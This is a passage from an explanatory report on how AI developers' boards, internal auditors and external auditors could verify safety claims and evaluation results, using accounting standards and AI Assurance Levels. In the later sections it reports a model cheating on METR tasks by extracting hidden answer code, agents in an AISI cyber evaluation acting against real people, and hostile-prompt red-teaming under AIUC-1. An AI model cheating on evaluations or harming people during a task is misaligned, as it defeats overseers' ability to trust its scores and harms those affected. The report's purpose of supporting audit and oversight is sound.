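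The Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing in 2021, after two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people. No board committee was directly responsible for aircraft safety, and the directors heard about it largely when managers chose to raise it. The shareholders also alleged that, after the first crash, the board treated the aircraft's problems as a public relations matter. The case settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid to the company. Both rulings came at an early stage, when judges assume the allegations are true, so neither court found that the directors had acted in bad faith.

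Model safety looks mission critical for a company that sells little besides AI models. The argument is weaker for Google and Meta, which earn most of their money from advertising. Shareholders also need more than a mission-critical risk to sue directors successfully. In 2022, the Court of Chancery dismissed a suit against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company that hackers had used to reach its customers. The judge accepted that cybersecurity was critical to the business, but the shareholders had not shown that directors let the company break the law or otherwise acted in bad faith. State AI laws may make this easier to show at AI developers, because a board that knowingly let its company ignore its own published framework could now be tolerating a breach of statute.

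Even so, the duty is only to make a good-faith effort. A board with a safety committee, a standing agenda item and regular reports would probably meet it even if the reports were wrong, as long as the directors had no reason to suspect that. Shareholders sue on the company's behalf, so any damages go to the company and not to people a model has harmed. The Court of Chancery held in a 2023 case about McDonald's that officers have a similar duty within their own areas, so a head of safety who deliberately hid a warning could also be liable.

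OpenAI's directors have an additional obligation to consider only the company's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, in decisions about safety and security. The attorneys general of California and Delaware secured this commitment when they allowed the company to restructure in 2025.

### Who approves risk decisions now

At the leading developers, executives usually make the decision and inform the board. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July 8, internal experts draft each risk report and collect criticism from colleagues. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then approve the report and decide whether it is adequate. After that, they send it, with the internal criticism, to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose Anthropic's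 directors.

One exception is that the board and the Trust must both approve the report if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that its models add little to the risk that other companies' AI already poses. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* also describes this as a commitment for special cases. The directors' explicit approval is not necessarily required when the argument for going ahead depends on a disputed test result.

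Other parts of the policy would help a director who had to sign an attestation. Staff can report suspected breaches anonymously, and the board gets a quarterly update on these reports, whether or not an investigation has confirmed them. At least 200 employees receive the full risk report, so many people could notice if it left something out. In April, Anthropic also gave the Trust the power to request an outside review and approve the reviewers. But reviewers get the report up to a week after the board does and have 30 days to comment, so their criticism will normally arrive after the executives have made their decision. Anthropic wants to move the review earlier.

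Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without the group's participation. The Future of Life Institute has urged OpenAI to remove leadership's power to override the group.

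The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. OpenAI (2025) said the committee can delay a release until its safety concerns are resolved. That is a real power, but the committee can use it only if it knows there is a problem. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that it has any dedicated staff.

Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and Europe, the company writes a justification for each covered model. It explains why OpenAI considers the remaining risk acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would stop holding. A director could use those conditions as a list of questions for every later meeting. The framework makes the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary responsible for oversight under the EU rules,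 but doesn't name anyone who must sign the justification. OpenAI's published verdicts don't name individuals either. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes the company's finding that both models meet its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, in which OpenAI writes "we determined".

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was revising its Preparedness Framework. In the 2025 version, OpenAI promised to update the framework before any model reached a Critical level, but did not set out the safeguards such a model would need. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI designated its Astra model Critical before making that update. Anyone signing off on Astra's safeguards at that point would have had no settled criteria for judging them.

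Less is public about Google DeepMind and Meta. The Future of Life Institute could not tell which body inside Google DeepMind, if any, can halt a release independently of the executives. It recommended that Meta set up a way to audit compliance with its safety framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gave Meta 75% for its rules on when a release can go ahead but only 25% for having a management committee on risk, because its framework merely mentions a leadership team.

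Stelling and colleagues scored the written frameworks of twelve developers. Seven received 0% for internal audit: OpenAI, Meta, Amazon, Nvidia, Magic, Naver and Cohere. Google DeepMind and xAI got 10%, and Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 got 25%. Microsoft scored highest, at 50%, for placing its framework under the company's normal internal audit, though it was unclear whether those auditors would examine AI risks or only check whether staff had followed procedure. A zero means that the framework contains no commitment to internal audit, and a large company like Amazon or Meta certainly has internal auditors for its finances. The scores also predate the 2026 frameworks. Still, they suggest that most developers had not promised that an independent team would check how test results are reported up to the board.

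### What internal audit could add

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer could have its auditors examine. They could examine the model itself, for example by checking whether a dangerous-capability test measures what it is supposed to. They could also examine the systems around the model, such as logging, access controls and incident response, or its governance, meaning who makes decisions, on what information, and who can stop them. Governance audits are the cheapest and their findings last longest, but they can miss a technical failure completely. Equifax, the American credit agency, had risk registers and incident policies on paper before its 2017 data breach, but attackers got in through a known flaw that the company had not patched.

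How much an auditor can conclude depends on access. Organisation charts and policies show what a company intends, and written procedures show whether its controls are well designed. Only interviews, incident records and technical logs can show whether the controls work in practice, and these are also the most dangerous materials to leak. Gomez and colleagues suggest secure rooms and time-limited access. Where neither is possible, they recommend that auditors offer only limited assurance and explain what they could not see.

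That trade-off affects who should do the work. Employees can see sensitive material without it leaving the company, but outsiders may not trust a company to check itself, and an engineer who moves into audit may end up checking controls they helped design. An outside firm looks more independent, but the company must share more secrets with it, and the firm may also be selling the company other services. Gomez and colleagues favour a mixture, in which a chief audit executive inside the company brings in specialists and decides what each may see.

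Timing the audits is harder. Companies in most industries audit their high-risk areas about once a year. Gomez and colleagues cite an average of roughly 110 days between major model releases, so a yearly audit would cover about one release in three. More frequent audits take safety staff away from safety work. As a compromise, the paper proposes auditing governance yearly, monitoring technical controls automatically, and running quick reviews, each lasting six to eight weeks, after an incident or a sudden change. Even a six-week review would not finish in time for a launch ten days away, so a board that wants an audited figure for a particular release would have to delay the launch.

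### Two statements compared

With a working chain behind them, directors might sign something like this about the invented test:

> We have read the evaluation report on Model X, internal audit's memo on it, and the test team's list of failures. We questioned the heads of safety and internal audit on March 5. We believe the release version, tested without a system prompt and marked under the published rules, complied with 10 of the 10,000 requests in the test set. Internal audit re-marked 1,000 replies, including the 10 failures, and changed no result. It could not examine two abandoned test runs. We express no view on other kinds of request.

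A marketing department might prefer this one:

> The board certifies that Model X is safe and that its safeguards prevent harmful use.

The first statement is defensible because someone could check each sentence against a document, and because it discloses a gap. A careful reader would want to know about the two abandoned runs, so leaving them out could mislead. A careful director might refuse to sign until internal audit had seen them. However the statement is worded, the figure means little if the requests were easy to recognise as harmful.

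The second claims too much. There are no criteria for "safe", so nobody could have checked it. "Prevent" allows no exceptions, but the company's own test had found ten. The directors would also be making a promise about situations that no test had covered. If something went wrong, they could hardly argue that their belief had been reasonable, as the California and Illinois exceptions for good-faith statements both require.

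A fair objection is that the first statement reads as if a lawyer wrote it, and that personal liability would mostly produce more such text without changing the model. The threat of a lawsuit could even make things worse, because people have a reason to run fewer tests or keep bad news out of writing if a recorded failure can later be used against the person who signed. After 2002, companies changed how they made their profits look better, which shows that they can adapt to a certificate without becoming more honest.

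But cautious wording has some value when the alternative is the second statement, which would give a hospital or an insurer false confidence. A director who has to name the documents behind a claim must first make sure they exist, so people have to keep the list of failures and re-mark the replies. That work might uncover a faulty scoring program or a monitor that was switched off. The objection is much stronger against liability for bad outcomes, which would punish honest mistakes, than against liability for concealing a known failure or for never setting up a way to hear about one. New York's cybersecurity rule also suggests a way to reduce the incentive to hide bad news, by letting signatories report what went wrong and when they will fix it, so that they don't have to choose between a clean certificate and silence.

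## How an external audit runs, from criteria to opinion

An external audit starts with the developer's written claim and ends with a signed opinion on it. Accountants have two general rulebooks for auditing something other than a company's accounts. The international one is *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). American certified public accountants (CPAs) follow the AT-C sections from their professional body, the AICPA.

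Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed attestation changes* describes the AT-C sections as building blocks. Section 105 covers every engagement, the 200s cover the type of service, and the 300s add rules for particular subjects, such as compliance with laws. None of the 300s deals with AI, so someone auditing a safety claim has a general procedure to follow but must work out the technical part without guidance from these sections.

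For example, the directors of Model X's developer have signed a statement reporting 10 failures in 10,000 harmful requests. The developer now asks an audit firm to check that figure for publication.

### Accepting the work and settling the criteria

The firm must first decide whether it can do the job. According to Ciferi, a guide to ISAE 3000, the firm needs competence in both auditing and the subject, evidence it can obtain, and an engagement with a rational purpose. It should decline if the developer kept the scores but deleted the model's replies, or if nobody on its team, and no specialist it can hire, can tell whether the chemistry in a reply would work.

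The developer then supplies its assertion in writing. If it refuses, the auditor should normally withdraw, according to *AT Section 501*, an archived standard from the PCAOB, the American regulator of company auditors. American accountants can also perform a direct examination under section 206, in which the auditor measures the subject against the criteria instead of checking the client's measurement, according to MNCPA, the Minnesota society of CPAs. This is close to a third-party evaluation, except that the auditor still gives an opinion.

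The criteria here are the developer's marking rules. MHA, a British audit firm, lists five qualities that ISAE 3000 requires of criteria: relevance, completeness, reliability, neutrality and ease of understanding. The rules would be incomplete if they did not cover replies in which the model refuses and then helps anyway. Their neutrality would be in doubt if the developer wrote them after seeing which replies it needed to excuse.

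Reliability is often the hardest to achieve. If two trained people mark the same 10,000 replies and disagree on 300 of them, a claim of exactly 10 failures means little, because the number of disagreements is thirty times the number of failures claimed. The developer would have to tighten the marking rules and mark everything again before an auditor could give an opinion.

Readers must also be able to see the criteria. The developer can publish the marking rules while keeping the test requests secret.

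### How much checking to buy

The client and the firm also agree on the type of service. In an examination, the auditor gathers enough evidence for reasonable assurance and gives a positive opinion. In a review, the auditor does less and gives limited assurance. For Model X, the conclusion of a review might read:

> Based on our review, nothing came to our attention that causes us to believe the developer's figure of 10 failures in 10,000 requests needs material correction under the published marking rules.

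An auditor who has looked at very little can write that sentence truthfully, so the work behind it matters. A reviewer mostly asks questions and looks for unusual numbers, for example by comparing the new failure rate with the previous model's. Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed revisions to examination and review engagements in the attestation standards* describes an AICPA draft meant to clarify how a review differs from an examination. Under the draft, questions alone would not be enough for a review, but a reviewer would not have to obtain evidence that the company's information is accurate and complete. A reviewer could therefore accept a test log with two runs missing, because only an examiner would have to look for gaps.

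A third service, agreed-upon procedures, gives no assurance. The auditor carries out the checks that the client has agreed to and reports the findings, such as "We re-marked 500 replies and disagreed with the developer on two." Readers have to decide whether 500 was enough and whether anyone chose those replies because they were easy. The accounting firm Sensiba already sells this service for AI (*AI Accuracy*). It can be useful to a hospital that knows exactly which checks it wants, but a company could easily pass it off as an audit in a press release.

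The assertion must also include the date or period it covers. AICPA's *Attest Engagements* (2016), which newer standards have replaced, allowed either a point in time or a period. The Model X figure applies to one version of the model on the days of the test. For a claim that "our monitor covered all internal use from January to June", the auditor needs logs and records of changes from all six months, because finding the monitor running on June 30 would support a claim about that day only. Developers often write "we monitor internal use" with no dates, and an auditor should ask for the dates before starting.

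### What size of error matters

Materiality determines how thoroughly the auditor has to check. In a financial audit, a common starting point for the threshold is about 5% of pre-tax profit, so a company reporting a profit of $100 million could be off by roughly $5 million before the auditor objected.

Applying that rule to Model X gives absurd results, because the limit depends on whether the developer reports refusals or failures. The model refused 99.9% of requests, and 5% of that is about five percentage points, so the auditor would tolerate about 500 additional harmful replies. If the developer reports the 10 failures instead, 5% is half a reply.

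A better approach is to base materiality on how many extra failures would change a reader's decision. One extra failure would be material to a regulator with a limit of 0.1%, while it would take 40 to be material to an insurer that raises its price at 0.5%. The auditor should set materiality for the most demanding reader the report is meant to serve, or restrict who may rely on the report.

Small errors can also be material when added together. Suppose the auditor decides that 10 extra failures would be material, then finds four failures wrongly marked as passes, three lost in a damaged file and five removed by a faulty filter. No single error reaches the limit, but the total is 12.

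Some errors matter because of their kind. If the developer marked a reply as a harmless refusal when it contains a working step towards a nerve agent, most readers would want to know, even though correcting the error only raises the count of failures from 10 to 11. An auditor can handle this by setting two limits, for instance 10 for ordinary failures and zero for those that could contribute to mass casualties.

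The importance of an error in a dangerous-capability score depends mostly on how close the score is to the threshold at which the developer has promised to act. Suppose a developer tests a model on 200 bioweapons tasks and has promised stronger safeguards if the model succeeds at 20% of them, or 40 tasks. If the developer reports 30 successes, an error of 10 tasks would change what it has to do. If it reports 38, an error of two would. If it reports 100, an error of 10 in either direction would leave the safeguards due, though it might matter to someone comparing two models. The direction of the error also matters, because an overstated score leads to unnecessary safeguards, while an understated one can lead to the release of a dangerous model without them.

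### From risks to evidence

Before testing, the auditor lists the ways the figure could be wrong. The AICPA's draft mentions several characteristics to consider, and most fit an AI test fairly well. The auditor asks whether the replies came from the release version, whether the total includes every run, whether anyone put a reply in the wrong category, and whether the published sentence mentions that the test used no system prompt.

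The draft also calls for more attention to fraud. Here the auditor would ask who benefits from a low failure rate. If 50 failures would have made the team that marked the replies miss its launch date, the auditor should check the marking more closely than the arithmetic. Because the concern is that failures were marked as refusals, the auditor would learn more from checking the 9,990 replies marked as refusals than the 10 marked as failures.

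The auditor can use other people's work but has to assess it first. The internal audit team at Model X's developer had already re-marked 1,000 replies, which might save the auditor some time if the team was competent and free of pressure. A contractor that ran the tests for the developer needs similar scrutiny. The AICPA's draft adds requirements for using the work of specialists the company hired, which should help in a field where most experts work for developers or sell services to them.

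The auditor keeps checking until the report is signed. O'Reilly's *AT-C 205 Assertion-Based Examination Engagements* lists "subsequent events", those after the date or period the claim covers, among the later steps. If an engineer finds a fault in the scoring program a week before the report is due, the auditor has to find out whether it affected the figure.

### The letter from management

Near the end of the audit, the developer's officers sign a letter of written representations. CPA Academy, a training provider for accountants, notes that auditors request these representations even in a direct examination, where the client makes no assertion. The officers accept responsibility for the subject and the criteria, and make statements about matters such as controls and the quality of the information. For Model X, the letter might include the line, "We have given you the records of every run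 of this test, including those we stopped early."

The auditor needs that line because nobody can fully prove that no other run exists. The auditor can still look for signs of one. If the letter covers 10 runs and the company's computing records show 12 jobs of the same size in the same week, the auditor has to ask about the other two and may reasonably doubt the rest of the letter.

A representation can support other evidence but should not replace evidence that ought to exist. If the developer deleted the replies, a letter saying the marking was careful does not help much. The letter's main effect is to put an officer's name to each statement, so that an officer who hid something has lied in writing to an auditor. Readers of the published opinion don't normally see the letter, so they can't tell how heavily the auditor relied on it unless the auditor explains this in the report.

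### Four possible opinions

According to Safari Books Online's *AT-C 205 Examination Engagements*, the aim of an examination is an opinion on whether, in all material respects, the subject meets the criteria or the assertion is fairly stated. The auditor can express this opinion in four ways.

| Opinion | When the auditor gives it | Possible wording for Model X |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | Enough evidence and no material error | "In our opinion, the developer has fairly stated, in all material respects, that the model complied with 10 of the 10,000 requests under the published marking rules." |
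| Qualified | A material error or gap in the evidence, limited to one part | "Except for the 400 requests in Korean, for which the developer kept no replies, in our opinion the developer has fairly stated the result." |
| Adverse | A material error that undermines the whole claim | "In our opinion, the developer has not fairly stated the result. Under the published rules, the model complied with 100 requests." |
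| Disclaimer | A gap in the evidence so wide that the auditor cannot conclude | "The developer could not show which version of the model produced the replies. We express no opinion." |

An auditor would give an unmodified opinion to a developer that accurately reported 3,000 failures, because the opinion covers whether the figure is accurate, not whether it is good. If the auditor disclaims an opinion, the figure may still be correct.

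Adverse opinions on AI claims will probably be rare. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to work closely with developers, who can fix problems before publication. A developer that learns of the 90 extra failures in time can change its statement to 100 and receive an unmodified opinion. Readers then get the correct figure, but they may never learn that the first version was wrong by a factor of ten.

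Bad findings can also go unreported when an auditor withdraws. Under the AICPA's draft, an auditor who is missing crucial evidence in a review should withdraw if practicable and disclaim a conclusion only if not. If the audit was voluntary, there might then be no report at all, so a developer that announces an audit and never publishes the result gives readers some reason for suspicion. Withdrawing is harder when a law requires the audit. The archived PCAOB standard makes an exception for legally required examinations of internal controls, in which an auditor who cannot get a written assertion should disclaim an opinion, or give an adverse one if the evidence supports it. Brundage and colleagues would go further than a disclaimer and have auditors draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without good reason.

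### The four AI Assurance Levels

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for grading audits of a whole company, not only of one claim. They acknowledge that their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Duration and cost | Access | Main methods | What it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Queries to several versions of a model, with filters on or off; a few internal documents | The auditor's own tests, some attempts to break safeguards, interviews with key staff | Abilities that take skilled elicitation to bring out; practice that differs from the documents; undisclosed systems; deliberate concealment |
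| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; $1 million or more | Some access to models' inner workings; sample logs; computing records; staff in many roles | Repeating some of the company's tests; longer attacks; checking that the audited model is the one in use | Problems in areas not sampled; secret training runs; long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Everything, including all models' weights | Continuous monitoring; reviewing major decisions as the company makes them | Very sophisticated deception that corrupts the monitoring or involves several parties; compromised hardware supply chains |
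| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Everything, plus physical facilities, for several independent teams | Checks on the hardware itself, tamper-evident logs, surprise inspections | Entirely new evasion methods; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

To illustrate the last column, suppose the developer sells Model X with good safeguards, while 300 of its engineers use a stronger version with none. An AAL-1 auditor tests the product on sale and correctly reports that it is well protected. A reader who takes that finding as a verdict on the company makes what Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error, which means judging the whole by a part.

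An AAL-2 auditor could learn of the internal version from an interview or from inconsistent computing records, but could also miss it if it lay outside the sample. At AAL-3 the internal version is in scope from the start, and the auditor can see how the company uses its computers. The company would have to falsify its computing records to hide the internal version, and AAL-4 is meant to detect that by checking the machines as well as the records.

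A second kind of abstraction error arises when the product changes after the audit. The developer might loosen a filter the week after the auditor leaves, and the report would then describe a product that no longer exists. AAL-2 includes some monitoring for such changes. Brundage and colleagues also want every finding to list the assumptions it depends on and to lapse when one of them stops being true. Somebody would have to keep a register of which findings still hold, because a published report stays the same after a finding lapses.

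The last column is a prediction for the two higher levels, since the paper calls AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible at present. It described AAL-1 as achievable immediately and predicted that AAL-2 would be ready by early to mid-2026, given investment in standard methods and in protecting companies' secrets. With large investments, AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027.

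It is unclear whether the AAL-2 forecast held. METR's investigation of Anthropic has two features of AAL-2, staff interviews and access to internal records, but it concerns four incidents. An AAL-2 audit would also repeat some of the company's tests and look at its practices more broadly. The dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 have not arrived, but early 2027 looks optimistic for AAL-3. The White House Accord gives its signatories until December 31 just to hire an auditor, and AAL-3 calls for several accredited auditors who have unlimited access and are paid by someone other than the developer.

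Cost may slow adoption too. An AAL-2 audit could cost about $1 million, which is also the maximum penalty in Illinois the first time a developer fails to have any audit done. The Act does not mention AALs, so a developer could try to comply with a much cheaper audit.

### Where the two scales differ

AAL-1 and the accountants' lower level are both called limited assurance, and their conclusions sound alike, but the accountant's conclusion is about a figure that the developer published, while the AAL-1 conclusion is about what the auditor saw the model do. One of the paper's examples for AAL-1 is a finding of "no evidence" that a system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. AAL-1 also relies heavily on the company's written representations, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some other fields would not count it as an audit.

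AAL-2 has no match in the accountants' scheme. In its example conclusion, the auditor "independently reproduced" the company's capability tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure. This is a positive conclusion, like an opinion with reasonable assurance, but the auditor has to assume that the company is not actively deceiving anyone. AAL-3 is the nearest to reasonable assurance in strength, because its conclusions should be "highly likely to be true". AAL-4 draws on the verification of arms control treaties and has no counterpart in ordinary auditing.

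The two scales also measure different things. Reasonable assurance describes confidence in a particular claim, however narrow, while an AAL combines confidence with how much of the company the auditor saw and for how long. Four people spending two minutes on each reply could read all 10,000 of Model X's replies in about two working weeks. Their work could help the firm give reasonable assurance on the figure of 10, even though the firm would have seen less of the company than an AAL-1 auditor would. A reader worried about secret internal models would learn nothing from that opinion, even though "reasonable" sounds stronger than "limited". Comparing the wording of the signed opinions is therefore more useful than comparing their levels.

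### Whether the standards exist

CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports that Ninia Linero of TechNet, a technology industry group, objected to the Illinois audit requirement. Linero told a committee on May 20 that the requirement would make private firms reach "highly subjective determinations" about AI safety without established national standards or certifications. OpenAI and Anthropic, however, supported the bill.

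Daniel Didech, the bill's sponsor in the House, replied that legislators had looked into whether anyone could do the audits and had found a growing number of small specialist firms, as well as large international accounting firms with the necessary capabilities. Later amendments clarified who may act as an auditor and what the audit should include, and delayed the start from 2027 to 2028. The House passed the bill 110–0.

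Didech's reply shows at most that firms exist. It doesn't show that two of them would reach the same finding about the same developer, which was TechNet's concern. The general standards, ISAE 3000 and the AT-C sections, answer part of that concern by setting out how an auditor should plan, gather evidence and report on unfamiliar subjects. But they require suitable criteria without supplying any, and AI safety lacks such criteria.

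The Act doesn't define "substantial" compliance. This matters most when a developer's framework is vague, because two competent auditors could easily disagree about whether a company had managed biological risks "responsibly". An auditor could at least publish the threshold it used, such as treating any missed pre-release test as a material deviation, so that readers could see where another auditor might have decided differently.

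The Act's wording adds a smaller difficulty, because American accountants usually use "generally accepted auditing standards" to mean the rules for auditing financial statements, which are separate from the AT-C sections. Cooley points out that AI audits, unlike the audits companies already know, involve complex judgements about catastrophic risk and whether safeguards work. Section 315, on compliance, seems to fit the Illinois audit better than the financial rules do, but the Act does not specify which to use.

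### What the AICPA is changing

The AICPA's revision of its attestation standards will not supply the missing criteria. The announcement (AICPA, 2026) lists sustainability, digital assets, cybersecurity and governance among the newer subjects that prompted the revision, but does not mention AI. The drafts contain new sections only for sustainability.

The revision would also not become mandatory until more than 17 months after Illinois starts requiring audits. It would apply to engagements that begin on or after June 15, 2029, though firms could adopt it early. Comments closed on June 30, and Bright Defense's *AICPA Advances 2026 Attestation Changes for SOC 2* reports that the board discussed them in August but has not approved a final text. Journal of Accountancy's *Auditing Standards Board proposes changes to attestation standards* gives 2027 as the expected year of adoption.

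A second AICPA project deals with AI more directly. SOC 2 is a widely used type of report in which an accountant examines a company's controls over its information systems. *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports that a draft update of the SOC 2 criteria is open for comment until January 15, 2027, and that KPMG expects the new version to cover emerging technologies such as AI. The updated criteria would help with questions such as who can change a model's filters, but would not define what counts as a harmful reply.

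The AICPA's pilot with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that certifies and insures AI agents, includes tests of the AI systems themselves. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reported the partnership on October 19, and Journal of Accountancy expects a full launch in early 2027. The pilot combines SOC 2 with AIUC's own standard, AIUC-1 (The Professions Cloud, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*, 2026). AIUC-1 has more than 50 controls, which cover risks such as agents taking unauthorised actions (*What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*).

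Under AIUC-1, an accounting firm examines the agent's code, settings and logs, while AIUC attacks the agent with thousands of hostile prompts, according to Sensiba (2026), whose first such audit was of Cresta, a customer-service company. Schellman (2026), the first firm authorised to do these audits, adds that AIUC issues the certificate and that testing is repeated every quarter. The accounting firm therefore doesn't need its own team of hackers, and the quarterly testing partly addresses the problem of products that change after an audit.

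So far the certificates are for business tools. KPMG obtained one for an agent that interviews its staff about their expertise, and a KPMG representative told CFO Dive that it was "evidence of rigor" but gave no immunity from risks. Testing whether such an agent leaks a client's data is a much narrower job than judging whether a frontier model could help someone make a weapon. The pilot could still give accountants practice in working with people who test AI systems by attacking them, and some accountants may need that experience when the first Illinois audits begin in 2028.

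## Checking a reported evaluation result

An auditor has to work out whether a model really earned its score, and the attestation standards give little guidance on how. On December 1, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over a hardened simulated company network, called Zero Energy, in all 12 of its attempts. Anyone attesting to that figure would need to know exactly which model was tested, under what conditions, how many times, and how AISI judged success.

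### Conditions belong in the claim

In Zero Energy, the model started on an attacker's computer with no login credentials and had to gain administrator control of the research department's Windows systems. AISI did not plant a way in. The institute warned in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that it had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not describe the product the public uses.

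Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists further conditions that made the task easier. The network had automated protection software, but no people or AI systems responded to attacks. AISI had turned off a group of Windows security features that didn't work well in the simulation. A mistake in the router's setup also let the model disguise its connections as coming from inside the network, so it could reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. The lack of internet access may have held the model back, and AISI thought that better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human guide could improve the results.

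A claim that an auditor could attest to might therefore read:

> GPT-6.2 Astra gained administrator control of the research systems in all 12 runs, with its cyber safeguards disabled and no internet access. It had no login credentials but began with unintended access to internal services. Automated protection was running, but no person was defending the network.

Test conditions are easily lost when they are reported separately from the number. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports the setup error clearly but calls Zero Energy a "small, weakly defended company network", which is how AISI described an earlier, easier test.

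An auditor would need to give the setup error the most attention, because AISI had not intended it. The auditor could confirm the fault in the router's settings and then check the logs to see whether each run used the shortcut. If all 12 did, the result does not show whether Astra could have broken in from outside. AISI plans to test both starting positions in its next version.

### Which model took the test

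One product name can cover several models. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's earlier test, The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later checkpoint (a version saved at a different point in development), under the same name, completed the test in 6 of 10 attempts.

An auditor should identify a model by a hash of its weights. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters even one number in the file. If the hash in the test log matches the hash of the weights on the servers that customers use, the weights are the same.

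The rest of the product may still differ. To measure how well Claude Opus 5.5 could run a covert influence campaign, Anthropic tested a "helpful-only" variant with reduced safety training. OpenAI gave METR both the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol for its evaluation (METR, 2026). Such variants help show what a model could do if its safeguards failed, but their scores don't show what an ordinary customer would get. The auditor has to compare the filters, system prompt and safety training in the tested setup with those in the product, and check that the claim names the setup that was tested.

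### Prompts, tools and effort

METR's main measure of ability is the time horizon, the length of task, timed by how long skilled people take, at which a model succeeds half the time. In November 2025, METR estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. METR used its own scaffold, the software that gives a model instructions and lets it use tools. With OpenAI's Codex scaffold, the estimate fell below an hour, although METR could not run the two on exactly the same tasks. A developer that wanted to stay under a danger threshold could choose the weaker scaffold and still report an accurate score.

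Elicitation is the effort to bring out everything a model can do, and it includes letting the model work for longer. METR allowed Codex-Max up to 32 million tokens (pieces of text) per attempt and found only modest gains beyond 5 million. An auditor can ask any developer for the same comparison. If the score is still rising at the token limit, it is only a minimum estimate of what the model can do.

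The tools a model is allowed to use can also change between tests. In August 2026, AISI disclosed that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had used their internet access to act against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the tighter internet controls that followed. A model that AISI tested with open access in July may have had an advantage over one that it tested in October, so an auditor should check which tools each model could use before accepting a comparison of their scores.

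### Attempts, and the ones nobody reported

The word "solved" can describe very different results. Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts and, AISI reported, got through an average of 22 of its 32 steps. GPT-6.2 Astra completed Zero Energy in every attempt. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22 short challenges at least once. The number solved at least once rises with the number of attempts. A model that succeeds one time in ten has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. This may be the right measure if the worry is an attacker who can keep trying, but it means little unless the claim gives the number of attempts.

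GPT-6 Astra, the older of the two Astra models, succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs at Zero Energy. An infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth run, which AISI disclosed and excluded from the results. An auditor would read that run's error log to confirm that the model had not caused the problem, and ask whether AISI had a rule for excluding runs before it saw the results. The exclusion makes little difference here, because counting the run as a failure would only lower the success rate from 100% to 92%.

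Choosing among results after testing can matter much more. METR combined the best performance on each task from all the agents it had tested, and calculated that this hypothetical agent would have a time horizon of about 10 hours, nearly four times that of Codex-Max alone. A developer that repeated a test many times and kept the best result for each task would similarly inflate its score. If the test measured a dangerous capability, the developer would be tempted to keep the worst results instead.

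Brundage and colleagues point out that public information rarely shows whether a developer softened or withheld negative findings. The auditor can search the company's computing records for evaluation runs that the company did not report, as it does when checking management's letter.

### Whether the marking is right

METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows that a score can depend heavily on how cheating is counted. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11 hours. Discarding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

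All three figures come from the same runs, and METR considered none of them a robust measurement. An auditor could verify the arithmetic behind any of them, so the attested claim has to state which rule was used to score detected cheating. The auditor also has to check how well METR's methods detect cheating, because an undetected attempt counts as a success under every rule.

The auditor can test a grader, whether a person or a program, by re-marking a sample of answers without seeing the original marks. The sample needs to include both passes and failures. METR read many of the failed runs of an earlier Codex-Max checkpoint and identified seven faulty tasks. Removing them raised the time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes, but METR called this procedure highly biased, because reading only failures cannot reveal undeserved passes.

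### A repeatable score that measures the wrong thing

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects. A model gets a description of a fault and the code from before the repair, and a program tests its solution. OpenAI published the set in August 2024, after three experts had independently reviewed each problem, and developers widely reported their scores on it. An auditor could have confirmed many of those scores by rerunning the test. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) explains why the company stopped using the set anyway.

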